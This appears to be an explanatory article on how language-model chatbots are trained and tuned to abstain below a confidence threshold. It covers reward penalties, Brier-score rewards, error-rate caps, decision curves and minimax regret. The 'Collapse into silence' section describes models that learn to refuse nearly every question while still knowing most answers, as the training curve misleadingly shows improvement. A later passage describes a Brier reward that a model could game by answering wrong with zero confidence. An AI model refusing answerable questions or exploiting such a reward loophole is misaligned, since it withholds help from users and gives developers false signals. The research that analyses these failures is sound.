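So one model can learn to respond to the threshold, but 81% is well short of 90%. The shortfall is worst on factual recall. On SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience, both sizes of model scored lower, averaged over all the thresholds, than they would have by never answering. The ibuprofen question is closer to those tests than to the mathematics problems the method did well on. A developer would also have to check that the training still works when the prompt is reworded, since Moon's didn't.

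Removing the division isn't enough by itself. Terven and colleagues also left it out, but in their runs that trained the model on each question at every threshold, raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by only 2 percentage points. Coverage fell about as much in a control group whose rewards ignored the stated threshold. Terven and colleagues trained on only 504 questions and kept *b* at 1 throughout, which He and colleagues found too weak to teach the difference.

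### Collapse into silence

With a penalty of 20, Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle model learned to abstain on everything. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen even when a model knows many of the answers.

Suppose a model starts by answering every question and loses points on average. Training makes it less likely to answer, and because the same parameters govern easy and hard questions, it answers fewer of both. Once it almost never answers, it almost never earns a point for being right, so training does little to make it start again. Developers usually add a term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but that pull weakens too. Both effects are proportional to *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the probability of answering. This factor is 0.25 when *a* is 0.5 and about 0.001 when *a* is 0.001.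 The average reward rises towards 0 as the model stops answering, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

To test this, Che and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters and tracked 500 questions it did well on. Its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it was still right 94 to 97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, and the model kept answering the easy ones. In a single run, a larger model collapsed just as fast but recovered after more than 6,000 steps. The researchers had chosen a mix of questions on which answering everything loses points, so an easier mix may avoid the collapse.

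Their remedy is to train the model to answer every question and report a confidence, *c*, and to apply the threshold only after training. The reward includes a Brier score term, 1 − (*y* − *c*)², where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This term is highest on average when *c* equals the model's real chance of being right.

Used alone, this score can reward a model for deliberately answering wrong. A calibrated model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.79 on average, but it could score 1 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting zero confidence. Che and colleagues therefore add a reward of more than 1 point for each right answer. With this training, the smaller model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. They read the confidence from the model's internal activations, so the result may not carry over to confidence that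 a model states in words.

A reward like this also suits a developer who has not yet chosen a threshold. Suppose a right answer scores 1 − *t*, a wrong one −*t* and an abstention 0, and the system answers whenever its confidence *c* is above *t*. Averaged over every *t* from 0 to 1, the reward is *c* − *c*²/2 for a right answer and −*c*²/2 for a wrong one. This equals half of *y* − (*y* − *c*)², where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and (*y* − *c*)² is the Brier score's squared error. Wu, Liu and colleagues trained on averages of this kind. A developer who trains this way can choose or change *t* later without retraining.

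### A cap on the error rate

Some developers would rather promise that at most 5% of released answers are wrong than specify how bad an error is. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) presents CIC, a method for making this kind of promise. CIC uses the same kind of statistical bound as the earlier *COIN* (2025).

CIC needs a score that tends to be higher for doubtful answers, but it doesn't have to be a probability. The developer runs the model on labelled questions and, for each possible cut-off, counts the answers that pass and the errors among them. If 500 pass and 30 of those are wrong, the observed error rate is 6%, but the true rate could be higher, so CIC calculates an upper limit. One formula adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2*n*)) to the observed rate, where *n* is the number of answers that pass and δ is the accepted risk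 that the limit is too low. With δ at 0.05, this gives a limit of 11.5%, while an exact binomial calculation gives about 8%. CIC picks the loosest cut-off whose limit is within the cap on the error rate.

Dong and Shinnou prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, either CIC finds no acceptable cut-off or the true error rate among released answers is within the cap. The proof assumes that later questions come from the same source as the labelled ones, which was no longer true when Moon changed datasets. The proof also splits δ among all the candidate cut-offs, a precaution left out of the experiments.

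For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, the exact version with a 10% cap released 83% of answers, of which 9.1% were wrong. With a 5% cap it released 39%, of which 3.7% were wrong. Strict caps often could not be met. For six of the seven models, the simpler formula found no cut-off for a 5% cap on TriviaQA in any of 100 random splits of the data.

Finding no cut-off counts as a success under the guarantee, so the guarantee gives little assurance about the few cut-offs that are found when most attempts find none. With Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the exact version found a cut-off for a 5% cap on wrong answers among those released in only 14 of 100 splits. In those 14, an average of 5.5% of the released answers were wrong.

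Dong and Shinnou leave the cap to the user, who must judge how many unanswered questions an error is worth. This judgement is harder to see in a cap than in a threshold, because the trade-off a cap implies depends on which questions people ask. The calibrated system described earlier has 500 questions at 95% confidence, 300 at 70% and 200 at 40%. Under a 10% cap it can answer only the first group, since adding the second would make 14.4% of its answers wrong. If users ask 1,000 more questions at 95% confidence, adding the second group makes only 9.2% wrong, so the system now answers that group too. Although the user's view of errors hasn't changed, the implied error penalty has gone from at least 2.3 to at most 2.3.

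A cap on the overall error rate can also allow a high rate of dangerous errors when most answers are about harmless topics. If 2% of 900 answers about films are wrong and 30% of 100 answers about drugs are, the overall rate is 4.8%, within a 5% cap. The team could set a separate cap for drugs, but certifying a strict cap takes many test answers. For a 1% cap at 95% confidence, it takes at least 299 with no errors.

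Still, a cap is easy to explain and to audit. It makes the most sense where an outside standard exists, such as the error rate of the pharmacists who would otherwise answer the question.

### Comparing systems over a range

A developer who knows only that the threshold is somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9 may not need to narrow it down. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed decision curves in 2006 for doctors who couldn't agree on a treatment threshold. A decision curve plots the net benefit of a rule against the threshold. For a system that answers questions, the net benefit is

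(right answers − wrong answers × *t*/(1 − *t*)) / all questions

This is the score on the penalty scale, so Moon's 0.18, 0.05 and 0.01 are three points on the external threshold's decision curve. Never answering gives a flat line at 0.

If one system's curve is highest over the whole range, the developer can choose it without settling on a value. Recall system A, which got 900 of 1,000 questions right and 60 wrong, and system B, which got 700 right and 35 wrong:

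| *t* | Net benefit of A | Net benefit of B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.39 |

The curves cross at about 0.89, so a team whose range stops at 0.85 should choose A. If the range extends to 0.9, the team has to decide how much weight to give the values above 0.89.

### Choosing one cut-off for a range

If the developer has to set a single cut-off, *s*, one option is to minimise the largest regret. Regret is the extra loss from using *s* when the right threshold was *t*, and the largest regret is taken over all values of *t* from 0.6 to 0.9.

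Let a right answer be worth 1 and a wrong one 0, so that abstaining is worth *t*. As before, the chatbot chooses wrongly only when its confidence is between *s* and *t*, and it loses at most the gap between them. The worst cases are when *t* is at either end of its range, where the regrets are *s* − 0.6 and 0.9 − *s*. Setting the cut-off at 0.75 makes these equal, which minimizes the larger of the two.

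Now fix abstaining at 0 and a right answer at 1, so that a wrong answer is worth −*t*/(1 − *t*). This describes the same preferences at every *t*, but all the differences are 1/(1 − *t*) times as large. The regrets at the ends become (*s* − 0.6)/0.4 and (0.9 − *s*)/0.1, which are equal when *s* is 0.84. Fixing abstaining at 0 and a wrong answer at −1 gives a third result:

| Held fixed | Regret at *t* = 0.6 | Regret at *t* = 0.9 | Best cut-off |
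| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right and wrong answers | *s* − 0.6 | 0.9 − *s* | 0.75 |
| Right answer and abstaining | (*s* − 0.6)/0.4 | (0.9 − *s*)/0.1 | 0.84 |
| Wrong answer and abstaining | (*s* − 0.6)/0.6 | (0.9 − *s*)/0.9 | 0.72 |

The choice of scale matters here because regret compares losses at different values of *t*. The team had the same difficulty when it tried to average its members' figures.

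The developer can sometimes choose the scale by asking which values are uncertain. With ibuprofen, the team has a fair idea of how much a right answer helps compared with no answer, but it doesn't know how much harm a wrong one does. That is a reason to hold the values of a right answer and of abstaining fixed, and to use 0.84. If the team understood the harm well but was unsure of the benefit of an answer, 0.72 would be the better choice.

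Minimax regret also gives whoever sets the ends of the range a lot of influence over the cut-off. If the top rises from 0.9 to 0.98, Ema's figure, the cut-off rises from 0.84 to 0.96. The method is based only on the single question with the largest regret. If the team instead adds up the regret over questions spread evenly across all confidence levels, the original cut-off of 0.84 becomes 0.80.

The exact cut-off affects only the questions where the chatbot's confidence is between 0.6 and 0.9, which in the 1,000-question example are the 300 at 70%. For these, the chatbot could tell the woman that its answer has about a 70% chance of being right, and ask whether she wants it or would rather ring the pharmacist.
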